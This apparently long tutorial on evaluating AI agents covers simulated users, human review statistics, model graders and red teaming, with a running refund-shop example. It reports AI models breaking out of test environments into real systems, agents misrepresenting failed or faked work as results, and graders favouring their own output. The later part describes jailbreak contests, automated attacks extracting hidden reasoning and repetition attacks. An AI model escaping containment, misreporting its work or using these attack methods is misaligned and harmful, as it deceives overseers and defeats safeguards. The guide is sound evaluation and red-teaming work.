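The average conceals large differences between measures. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for its reactions to problems but only 45.1 for communication style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, yet its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. It would have been a poor choice for testing whether an agent copes with curt customers, but a good one for estimating the agent's success rate. Using a stronger model doesn't reliably improve the simulation, since Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

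A high index also doesn't rule out serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the behavioural part of the index by planting faults in simulated users. The team took real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games, and had a model replay each person's part. They then changed the replay in one of ten ways, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. The behavioural index detected none of the ten faults. Three other published sets of measures detected five or six each, and all missed the favouritism. The team's own set detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. The index might do better on customer service, the only kind of task on which Zhou and colleagues tried it, but a simulated customer can write much like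 a person and still accept the outcome when a refund never arrives.

### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

Telling the simulated customer to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues asked only for less politeness, which reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers and for participants in India and Kenya, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria.

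*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that has had better results. A program writes instructions for how each simulated customer communicates, for example as a distracted commuter who answers one question at a time. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program to make the resulting conversations more like real ones. In a blind test, 16 judges took these customers for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for τ²-bench's standard simulated customer. In 239 live chats with 36 people, an agent trained on conversations with the new customers succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained only with the standard customer. These results don't establish that an agent's success rate with the new customers would match its rate with people. The method also needs a collection of real conversations, which a shop that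 hasn't launched its assistant may not have.

### The limits of role-play

The people in both main studies were acting out a role. They had a scripted goal, had no money at stake, and were mostly paid volunteers who had agreed to finish the task. A real customer who is owed $15 might give up at the third question.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a confirmed payment. Chen gave a model the first part of a real conversation, asked it for the customer's next message, and had another model classify both that message and the real one. The simulation was nearly right for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, simulated customers showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real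 customers, and weighed up the offer in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly moved the error to its simulation of customers who did pay.

The shop should expect both simulated customers and paid participants to be more persistent than its real customers, although selling a matchmaking service is very different from paying refunds, and people have more reason to stay in a conversation when the shop owes them money. After launch, the shop can count how many people abandon a refund request, which neither kind of test can estimate well.

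In both main studies, people also talked to only one agent, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. Zhou and colleagues repeated five of their simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got largely the same ranking of simulated customers, but they didn't test that agent with people. Their participants were mostly English-speaking Americans, and three conversations per task are too few to say much about any one task. Seshadri and colleagues tested only retail tasks in English. The size of the gap could therefore be quite different for the shop's assistant, so the shop can't correct its results by subtracting 14 points.

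### Repeating part of the test with people

Zhou and colleagues don't recommend giving up simulation, which is fast and easy to repeat. They suggest comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The shop could do it like this:

1. Write down the conclusions it wants to draw, such as "version A is the best" or "at least 85% of requests succeed".
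2. Run every scenario in simulation with each version of the assistant, using at least two different models as the customer.
3. Choose perhaps 20 scenarios across the range of difficulty, including some where the assistant should refuse or hand over to staff. Then rerun them in simulation, so that lucky and unlucky results from the selection don't distort the comparison.
4. Recruit people who resemble the shop's customers in age, language and experience with chatbots, and give them the same instructions, assistant and grader. They shouldn't know which version they are using.
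5. Compare the rankings, the success rates at each difficulty level and the results for each group of people.

Suppose the shop tests three versions and has 100 conversations with people for each:

| Version | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% |
| B | 81% | 60% |
| C | 79% | 64% |

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues use *Kendall's tau* to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Here both rankings put A above B and A above C but disagree about B and C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

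The disagreement about B and C means very little, because they are only 4 points apart and the margin of error on the difference, with 100 conversations each, is about 13 points. Version A leads C by 16 points with people, so the simulation was good enough to pick A as the best version. It was too optimistic to support the conclusion that at least 85% of requests succeed, since only 80% succeeded when people used A.

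The shop should check the ranking directly even if its simulated customers seem lifelike. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulated users, and the one that behaved most like real users wasn't the one that most closely reproduced the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions.

### Conditions that people can't check

When a person replaces the simulated customer, the rest of the test is still artificial. A model that identifies the situation as a likely test may act more carefully than usual, or more recklessly because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

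Test environments can also fail to contain the agents inside them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models were told there was no internet access but broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed a breakout from one of its test environments the same month. Before the first trial, the shop should confirm that its test copy of the payment tool isn't connected to a real bank, rather than rely on telling the assistant that the money is pretend.

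## Having people review the work and measuring their verdicts

By now the shop has several hundred finished conversations with real people, and a program has checked every payment in them. The program can't check whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, or whether an experienced clerk would have handed the case to a manager. Those questions need human judgement, which the shop can get in four ways.

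| Design | What the reviewer does | Result | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a rubric | Checks each item on a written list | Share of items met | "It explains refusals well but forgets to mention next steps" |
| Choice between two outputs | Picks the better of two replies to the same request | Win rate | "The new version is better than the old one" |
| Expert accepts or rejects | Decides whether the reply is fit to send | Approval rate | "Our clerks would send nine replies in ten" |
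| User rating | Rates the conversation after taking part in it | Average rating | "Customers found it clear and polite" |

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "gives the reason for a refusal". Engineers can see from the separate items what to fix. But a reply can score high and still be unfit to send if it fails an important item. Anthropic describes rubrics where the weighted total has to reach a threshold, rubrics where every item has to pass, and mixtures of the two. A mixture suits the refund assistant, because a reply with a clumsy greeting can still pass, but one that promises money the shop doesn't owe should fail whatever its total.

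Reviewers often find it easier to choose between two replies than to score them, since they don't have to agree on what 7 out of 10 means. However, the reply they choose may still be bad. An expert's decision to accept or reject is closest to the decision a business has to make, though it depends on that expert's standard. Users' ratings are weaker evidence of correctness, as their disagreements with τ-bench's automatic check showed.

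### Setting up the review

1. Choose reviewers who can judge the claim, which means clerks for policy and customers for clarity. The engineers who wrote the assistant's instructions shouldn't review their own work.
2. Sample the outputs at random. If the clerks pick conversations that look interesting, they will get an approval rate for interesting conversations.
3. Write the standard as a question, such as "Would you send this reply unchanged?", and add some borderline examples. Two clerks should try it on about 20 replies before the review starts.
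4. Hide the source. The shop should remove version names, shuffle the order and mix in replies written by human clerks.
5. Give part of the sample to two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts.
6. Settle disputes by discussion or with a third reviewer, but keep the original verdicts, because the agreement figures have to come from those.

Rare kinds of conversation need a larger share of the sample. Suppose the assistant paid the customer in 90% of conversations and refused in 10%. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 refusals, so the clerks read 100 of each kind instead. They accept 95 of the payment conversations and 70 of the refusals. The approval rate for all conversations is then:

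(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 70%) = 92.5%

Dividing the 165 acceptances by 200 would give 82.5%, which is too low because refusals made up half of the sample. The shop should also publish the 70% rate for refusals, since the overall rate of 92.5% doesn't show how badly the assistant handles them.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

Suppose clerks compare two versions' replies to the same 100 requests. They prefer the new version 54 times and the old one 26 times, and have no preference 20 times. If a tie counts as half a win, the new version's *win rate* is (54 + 10)/100, or 64%.

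Comparing every pair of versions soon takes too long, because ten versions form 45 pairs. The *Bradley-Terry model* gets around this by giving each version a single strength, s, and assuming that:

Chance that reviewers prefer A to B = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. *Elo ratings*, which come from chess, express the same idea on a scale where only differences count. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, then:

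Chance that reviewers prefer A to B = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The shop's new version is therefore about 100 points ahead of the old one. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance, and 400 points means 91%. With only 100 comparisons, the win rate has a margin of about 8 percentage points, so the true lead could be from about 40 to 170 points.

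The model also predicts preferences between versions that nobody has compared directly. If version A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that reviewers will prefer A to C 76% of the time. That prediction can be wrong, because reviewers might prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its brevity, but C to A because C is much politer. One rating per version can't represent that cycle, so the shop should make at least some direct comparisons between every pair of versions it might release.

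Adding 500 points to every Elo rating would change none of the predictions, so you can't tell from a rating whether a version is good enough unless the list includes something of known quality, such as replies from experienced clerks.

### Cohen's kappa

Two clerks, Ana and Ben, now review the same 100 replies without seeing each other's verdicts.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
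| Ana accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 82 replies. But both accept most of what they read, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the replies. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If Ana accepted a random 80% and Ben a random 78%, the agreement expected by chance would be:

(0.80 × 0.78) + (0.20 × 0.22) = 0.668

Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

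κ = (0.82 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Textbooks often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but these cut-offs are only a convention. Looking at the rejections is more useful. Of the 30 replies that at least one clerk rejected, both rejected only 12. If the shop had asked only Ana, she would have passed 10 of the 22 replies that Ben rejected.

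Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. If Ana and Ben had each accepted half of the replies and still agreed on 82, kappa would be 0.64. If they had each accepted 91 and never rejected the same reply, they would also have agreed on 82, but kappa would be about −0.10. The shop should therefore publish the whole table and avoid comparing kappas from samples with very different approval rates.

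### Mistakes and differing values

The shop can learn more from the 18 disputed replies than from kappa. It should show both clerks the order record and the written policy, then ask each to explain their verdicts. Suppose the disputes turn out as follows.

In eight of the cases, one clerk made a mistake, such as misreading the delivery date, and changed the verdict after seeing the mistake. More training or a clearer screen would reduce such mistakes.

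In another six, the standard was unclear about whether a refusal has to include the exact date the 30 days ended. The shop needs to decide, rewrite the standard, and have both clerks review those replies again.

The last four are refusals on day 31 to customers whose parcels sat in a neighbour's flat for a week. Ana accepts them because the policy is clear, while Ben rejects them because he thinks a decent shop would make an exception. They agree about the facts and the policy, so neither has made an error. A third reviewer would produce a majority, but the result would depend on whom the shop happened to ask.

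The owner has to choose the policy in these cases. For matters of taste, such as how formal a reply should be, the shop can instead publish separate approval rates for different groups of reviewers. Training reviewers until they all give the same answer would raise kappa, but the approval rate would then reflect only the trainer's values.

### METR's study of software maintainers

Even experts reviewing professional work can disagree with earlier experts about a third of the time. METR found this in March 2026, when it tested whether the people who run software projects would accept AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

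METR recruited four active *maintainers*, people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had adopted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

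The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. When they asked for revisions, they gave a main reason, such as a failure to fix the problem, damage to other code or poor code quality. They also estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

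The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes. On average, though, they thought those changes were 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the automatic grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

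METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected without having the maintainers review them all, after a check on 27 problems found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. Because the maintainers saw several attempts at the same problem, METR also checked whether repetition affected their verdicts, and found that they became neither noticeably harsher nor more lenient. When METR counted any change more than 80% of the way to being acceptable as good enough, the scores were still about half of those from the tests.

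The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. METR made the comparison easier for the AI by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require. But maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. If that made them more likely to accept those changes, the baseline was too high and the adjusted scores were too low.

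The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap could reflect either the project's standards or that person's. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, but this result was weak and disappeared when METR counted only the models that led the field at release.

The reasons for rejection show progress that the approval rate doesn't. The approval rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one fell short only on code quality, which is easier to fix. The refund shop should likewise record whether a clerk rejected a reply for its tone or for a wrong payment.

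The shop can also copy METR's baseline by having clerks review replies from the assistant and from their colleagues without knowing which are which. If the clerks accept 92.5% of the assistant's replies and 95% of their colleagues', the assistant is close to the shop's current standard. But if they accept 99% of their colleagues' replies, they are rejecting the assistant's more than seven times as often.

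### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures expert approval of much larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Three reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with what the freelancer delivered, and each decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

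When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Some of the rise probably came from better set-ups. The first agents had $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service, so the 41.3% isn't an estimate of how well Fable 5.2 would handle refunds.

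Reviewers also choose between pairs of AI deliverables, and their choices give each agent an Elo rating on a scale where the human work is fixed at 1,000. These ratings rose steadily while the automation rate was still close to zero, which means agents were getting better even though almost none of their work was good enough for a client.

Scale Labs reports that the reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. When nearly every project fails, such a high agreement rate can't rule out guessing, though it doesn't show that the reviewers guessed. At an automation rate of 41%, chance agreement would be only about 52%, so the same 94.4% would be strong evidence of a shared standard.

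Epoch AI used a rubric to test whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average.

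Hong and colleagues still count a 65% score as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. The items the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. That report could meet many items, such as clear writing and complete data, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

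The team had also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough on the first attempt. This makes sense for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but it means the average doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that models can do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. A company choosing between them on benchmark scores alone would have missed that difference. Two Claude models did match the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Their work on that task would therefore pass by the contractor standard but fail by the employee standard, so a published approval rate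 has to state which standard the reviewers used.

### Errors that reviewers miss

One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Reviewers could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and anyone who judged the picture alone would probably have been impressed.

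The shop's clerks likewise need to see, next to each chat, the payment record, the order and the policy that applied that day. If the shop can't show them the evidence for a criterion, it should take that criterion off their list and have a program check it.

Good style can hide errors even from reviewers who have all the evidence. They may prefer a long, confident, well-organised reply to a short one that is more accurate. To measure this, the shop can take 30 correct and 30 incorrect replies and have someone write a plain and a polished version of each, with the same facts. Each clerk sees only one version of a reply. If clerks accept many more of the polished incorrect replies than the plain incorrect ones, style is affecting their verdicts. Asking them to judge the facts before the tone may help.

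Flattery is a greater risk with customers' ratings. A customer who asks for a refund on day 45 will probably prefer an assistant that agrees the rule is unfair and grants the refund. If the engineers choose the version with the highest ratings, they may get one that gives in to everybody. The shop should look separately at ratings for requests the assistant ought to refuse, and expect those ratings to be lower.

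Tired reviewers make a different kind of error. After 150 replies, a clerk may accept anything that looks familiar. METR tested whether maintainers judged differently after seeing the same problem several times, but not whether they got tired during a long session. To check for tiredness, the shop can plant replies with known errors throughout the day. If clerks catch 18 out of 20 in the first hour and 11 out of 20 in the last, the sessions are too long. Shuffling the versions at least keeps one version's replies from all coming up when clerks are tired.

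### Checking a model grader against people

Human review is too slow to repeat after every change to a system, so many teams have a model apply the same standard. Anthropic gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that moved from manual grading to model graders. Its product team wrote the criteria, and people occasionally check the grading.

The shop should start with replies that people have already judged, with any disputes settled. Engineers can use half of them to improve the grader's instructions, but they have to measure the grader's accuracy on the other half.

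| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People reject | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The grader agrees with people on 88% of the replies, and kappa is about 0.59. Both figures are higher than those for Ana and Ben. Its approval rate of 84% is also close to the people's 80%. But it accepts 16 of the 40 bad replies, so the shop couldn't rely on it to stop them.

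The shop could correct the approval rate for these errors. The grader accepts 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If p is the share of replies that people would accept, the grader's approval rate should be 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p), which gives:

p = (grader's approval rate − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40)

If the grader approves 90% of a new version's replies, p is about 91%. This assumes that the grader catches the new version's mistakes as often as it caught the old version's. If the new version's bad replies are more convincing and the grader accepts 60% of them, p is only about 86%.

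The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem with the Remote Labor Index. It built a model grader that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the grader until its approval rate for four older agents matched the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human reviewers | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
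| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader accepted only about 3% of all the older agents' projects, so it can have accepted at most about 3% of the failed ones. For GPT-5.5, it must have accepted at least 12% of the failed projects, even if it accepted every good one. The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the grader's weakness at using professional software, which the agents it grades share. If the grader can't open a 3D project, for example, it won't notice that the picture is fake.

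The grader still ranked the models in almost the same order as the human reviewers did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety adds that OpenAI found a similar limit with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. A model grader there agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

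RAND, a US research organisation, compared five ways of having a model apply a rubric, using four sets of work that experts had already graded. It warns that existing methods often give biased verdicts that differ from experts', especially in scientific and safety-critical fields. A model may also favour work like its own. In Hong's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the same model runs the refund assistant and grades it, the shop should have people check whether it grades the assistant's replies more leniently than clerks' replies of the same quality.

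The shop can use the grader for everyday comparisons, but people should judge a new sample of replies whenever the shop changes the assistant's model, the grader's model or the policy. That sample should include replies the grader accepted, because it accepted 16 bad ones.

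## Red teaming a system and measuring its resistance

None of the clerks or paid participants so far has tried to steal from the shop. Once the refund assistant is public, somebody will, and they may keep trying for weeks, so the shop recruits people to try first. It wants a list of weaknesses to repair and a measure of how hard the assistant is to cheat, and the list is much easier to get than the measure.

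### The steps of a red-team exercise

1. Write the threat model. The shop names two attackers: a customer with a real order who wants more than the policy allows, and a stranger who knows an order number and wants the buyer's refund. Both can use only the chat window.
2. Define success as an event that the records can confirm. "The assistant behaved badly" is a matter of opinion, but "the test account made a payment that the policy forbids" isn't.
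3. Set the access and the budget. The shop decides whether attackers may read the assistant's instructions, how many attempts they get, and what one attempt is. Here it is one conversation of up to 20 messages.
4. Choose attackers who resemble those in the threat model, or who are better at it.
5. Log every attempt, including the failures. Without them, nobody can calculate a rate.
6. Confirm each success. Someone outside the red team checks the payment record and whether the attacker kept to the rules.
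7. Rate the severity of each confirmed success on a scale written before the exercise.
8. Repair the fault and test again, with the saved attack and with new attempts by people who know about the repair.

Checking reported successes can greatly change a red-teaming result. In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on its Claude models. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, outside experts tried 22 combinations of a cybersecurity task and a protected model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic then read the logs and found that in nine of the 11, a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run some of the code. Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model carried out every step itself, so only two remained and the success rate fell from 50% to 9%.

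Which count to use depends on the threat model, which has to be defined in advance. A real attacker can use a second model, so the 50% figure is closer to the danger such a person poses, while the 9% figure is a better measure of how often the target's own safeguards failed.

Retesting only with saved attacks makes a repair look better than it is. Anthropic used three tests while improving its *classifiers* (separate programs that screen a model's conversations) to stop attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. When it replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, an attacker that adapts to the defences, needed only about three times as many requests to succeed as before. In real traffic, the success rate of such attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who had seen only the replay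 result would have expected a much lower rate on Opus 5. Other defences changed over the same period, so the drops in real traffic can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

### Choosing the attackers

Expert teams suit threats that require specialist knowledge. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* estimates that specialists need more than 100 hours with a model to learn what it can do in their field. Experts also do better with more access to the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers searched for faults faster when they could see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers assigned to their messages. Long collaboration also led the testers to more complex faults than a single round of testing would have.

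Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests testing Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a way past the safeguards that works on many different questions with little change.

A public contest attracts far more people, for a short time. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one that the company ran with Anthropic from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer forbidden questions on eight levels. HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two used different jailbreaks for different levels. Whether four teams or one defeated the safeguards depends on whether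 success means passing all eight levels by any method or doing so with a clearly universal jailbreak.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public also finds different problems from in-house teams. In-house teams tend to use the developer's categories of harm and may lack people from the places where the system will be used. NIST's pilot let any adult living in the US enrol in its online red-teaming event, and 457 people did. Organisers then chose a smaller team for an in-person exercise from the 30 top scorers. In a third event, run with Singapore's government, participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. These cases are a good argument for recruiting a wide range of testers, though the paper doesn't compare what the public found with what an in-house team found on the same systems.

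A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for each weakness they report, usually over weeks or months. The organiser can narrow the scope. For example, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* asked for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and took applications from experienced red teamers. In a later bounty on Anthropic's biological safeguards, participants worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker jailbreaks for three others.

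Automated attackers can run overnight and repeat the test on the next version, but the results depend heavily on how good the attacker is. With a similar budget, Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system succeeded on 75. If Anthropic had tested only with the older system, the same safeguards would have looked much stronger.

| Attackers | Most useful for | Main weakness | What their success rate depends on |
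|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Attacks that need specialist knowledge or inside access | Few people, high cost | Who is on the team and what it may see |
| Public contest | Many different people and ideas at once | Short, with uneven skill and effort | Who turns up and how the prizes work |
| Bug bounty | Long searches for faults worth paying for | Failed attempts may go unrecorded | Rewards, and when people give up |
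| Automated attacker | Large numbers of repeatable attempts | Can miss ideas that people have | The attacking model, its tools and its budget |

The shop's red team can consist of its refund clerks, who know the excuses customers give, and a few outsiders, who can supply new ones. It doesn't need weapons experts. An automated attacker can then take over for the repeated runs.

### One exercise, several success rates

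Suppose the red team pursues 40 goals, such as getting a second refund for a kettle, and makes 50 attempts at each, for a total of 2,000. Twenty attempts succeed, spread over eight of the goals.

Success per attempt = 20/2,000 = 1%

Success per goal within 50 attempts = 8/40 = 20%

Both figures are correct attack success rates. A company selling the assistant would prefer to publish the first, while a company selling red-teaming services would prefer the second. The per-goal rate is pass@k applied to the attacker, since one success in k attempts is enough. Because this rate can only stay the same or rise as k grows, it is almost meaningless unless k is also reported.

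People sometimes try to get from one rate to the other by calculation. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The shop can check this reasoning against its own log, up to the 50 attempts it made.

| Attempts per goal | Goals reached | Actual success per goal | Predicted from a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7.5% | 9.6% |
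| 25 | 5 | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 8 | 20% | 39.5% |
| 100 | Not tested | Unknown | 63.4% |

If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, attacks would have achieved about 16 goals within 50 attempts at each, but they achieved only eight. The formula fails here because some goals are much easier than others, which is also why it fails when applied to the average for a whole test file. In the extreme case, the eight goals each have a 5% chance per attempt and the other 32 have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each goal, attacks would have achieved about 20% of the goals, compared with 63% under the formula.

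Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who nearly succeeds will try something similar next time, which raises the chance of success. An attacker with one bad idea may repeat it 50 times and learn nothing after the first. A live shop might lock an account after three suspicious claims, preventing the fiftieth attempt. The true figure for 100 attempts could therefore be above 63% or well below it, and the shop can find out only by making the attempts.

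### Effort and severity

*Effort to first success* is the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker spends before an attack works. It is often more informative than whether any attack worked, because if most safeguards eventually fail, the useful difference between them is how long they last. In a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that some models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities have safeguards that people can consistently get round.

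In the shop's log, attacks first succeeded on the eight goals at attempts 4, 7, 9, 16, 22, 31, 38 and 47. The average is about 22, but the shop shouldn't publish that as the effort needed to cheat its assistant, because it leaves out the 32 goals on which all 50 attempts failed. The median over all 40 goals is more than 50 attempts.

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes relative to the prize. If a conversation takes six minutes, the goal reached on the fourth attempt took the attacker 24 minutes, which is decent pay if the prize is $40. The goal reached on the forty-seventh took nearly five hours, and most thieves would not work that long for $40. An automated attacker changes this calculation because it costs little to run.

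Anthropic compares versions of its classifiers using a median of this kind, the number of requests Anvil needs before half of its sessions have extracted a substantial amount of hidden reasoning. For Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 with an early version to 9,003 with the current one, and for Fable 5.1 it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also ran Anvil with the target's safeguards switched off. Most tasks then took between 100 and 1,000 messages, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 with the safeguards on. This comparison helps separate the effect of the safeguards from the difficulty of the tasks, some of which are hard even for a fully cooperative model.

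The last measure is the number of *distinct confirmed findings* at each level of severity. The shop can count two successes as one finding if a single repair would stop both. Its 20 successes turn out to have three causes:

| Finding | Severity | Successes | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's refund goes to a stranger's card | Critical | 3 | 2 |
| Second refund for the same item | High | 12 | 4 |
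| Refund a day or two after the deadline | Low | 5 | 2 |

The critical finding has the lowest success rate of the three, at 0.15% of attempts. If the engineers fixed only the late refunds, success per goal would fall from 20% to 15%, an apparent improvement of a quarter, but strangers could still collect other people's money. Averaging the three rows would not help the engineers, who need to start with the top row.

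### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft, argues that many comparisons of published attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It treats a success rate as an estimate, like a poll of how a country will vote. The quantity being estimated depends on a threat model with three parts: the criterion for success, the range of goals that the tested ones represent, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

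Two rates are good evidence about which system is safer if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*, and if each estimate is accurate. The paper illustrates the first requirement with a drug trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

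One study compared two methods of attacking a Llama 2 model. It reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, and concluded that its own was more effective. But the 31% came from one response per harmful request, while the 89% came from 392 responses per request, from which a program picked the most promising. If each response had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%. The new method may have been better, but these two rates can't establish that.

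The paper also tested how much repetition alone can do. On a smaller Llama 2 model with its randomness turned up, sending each harmful request 50 times without disguising it succeeded at least once for 83% of requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate methods on that model, and below 60% for many of the rest. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is little evidence that a method helps if it can't clearly beat simple repetition on the same budget.

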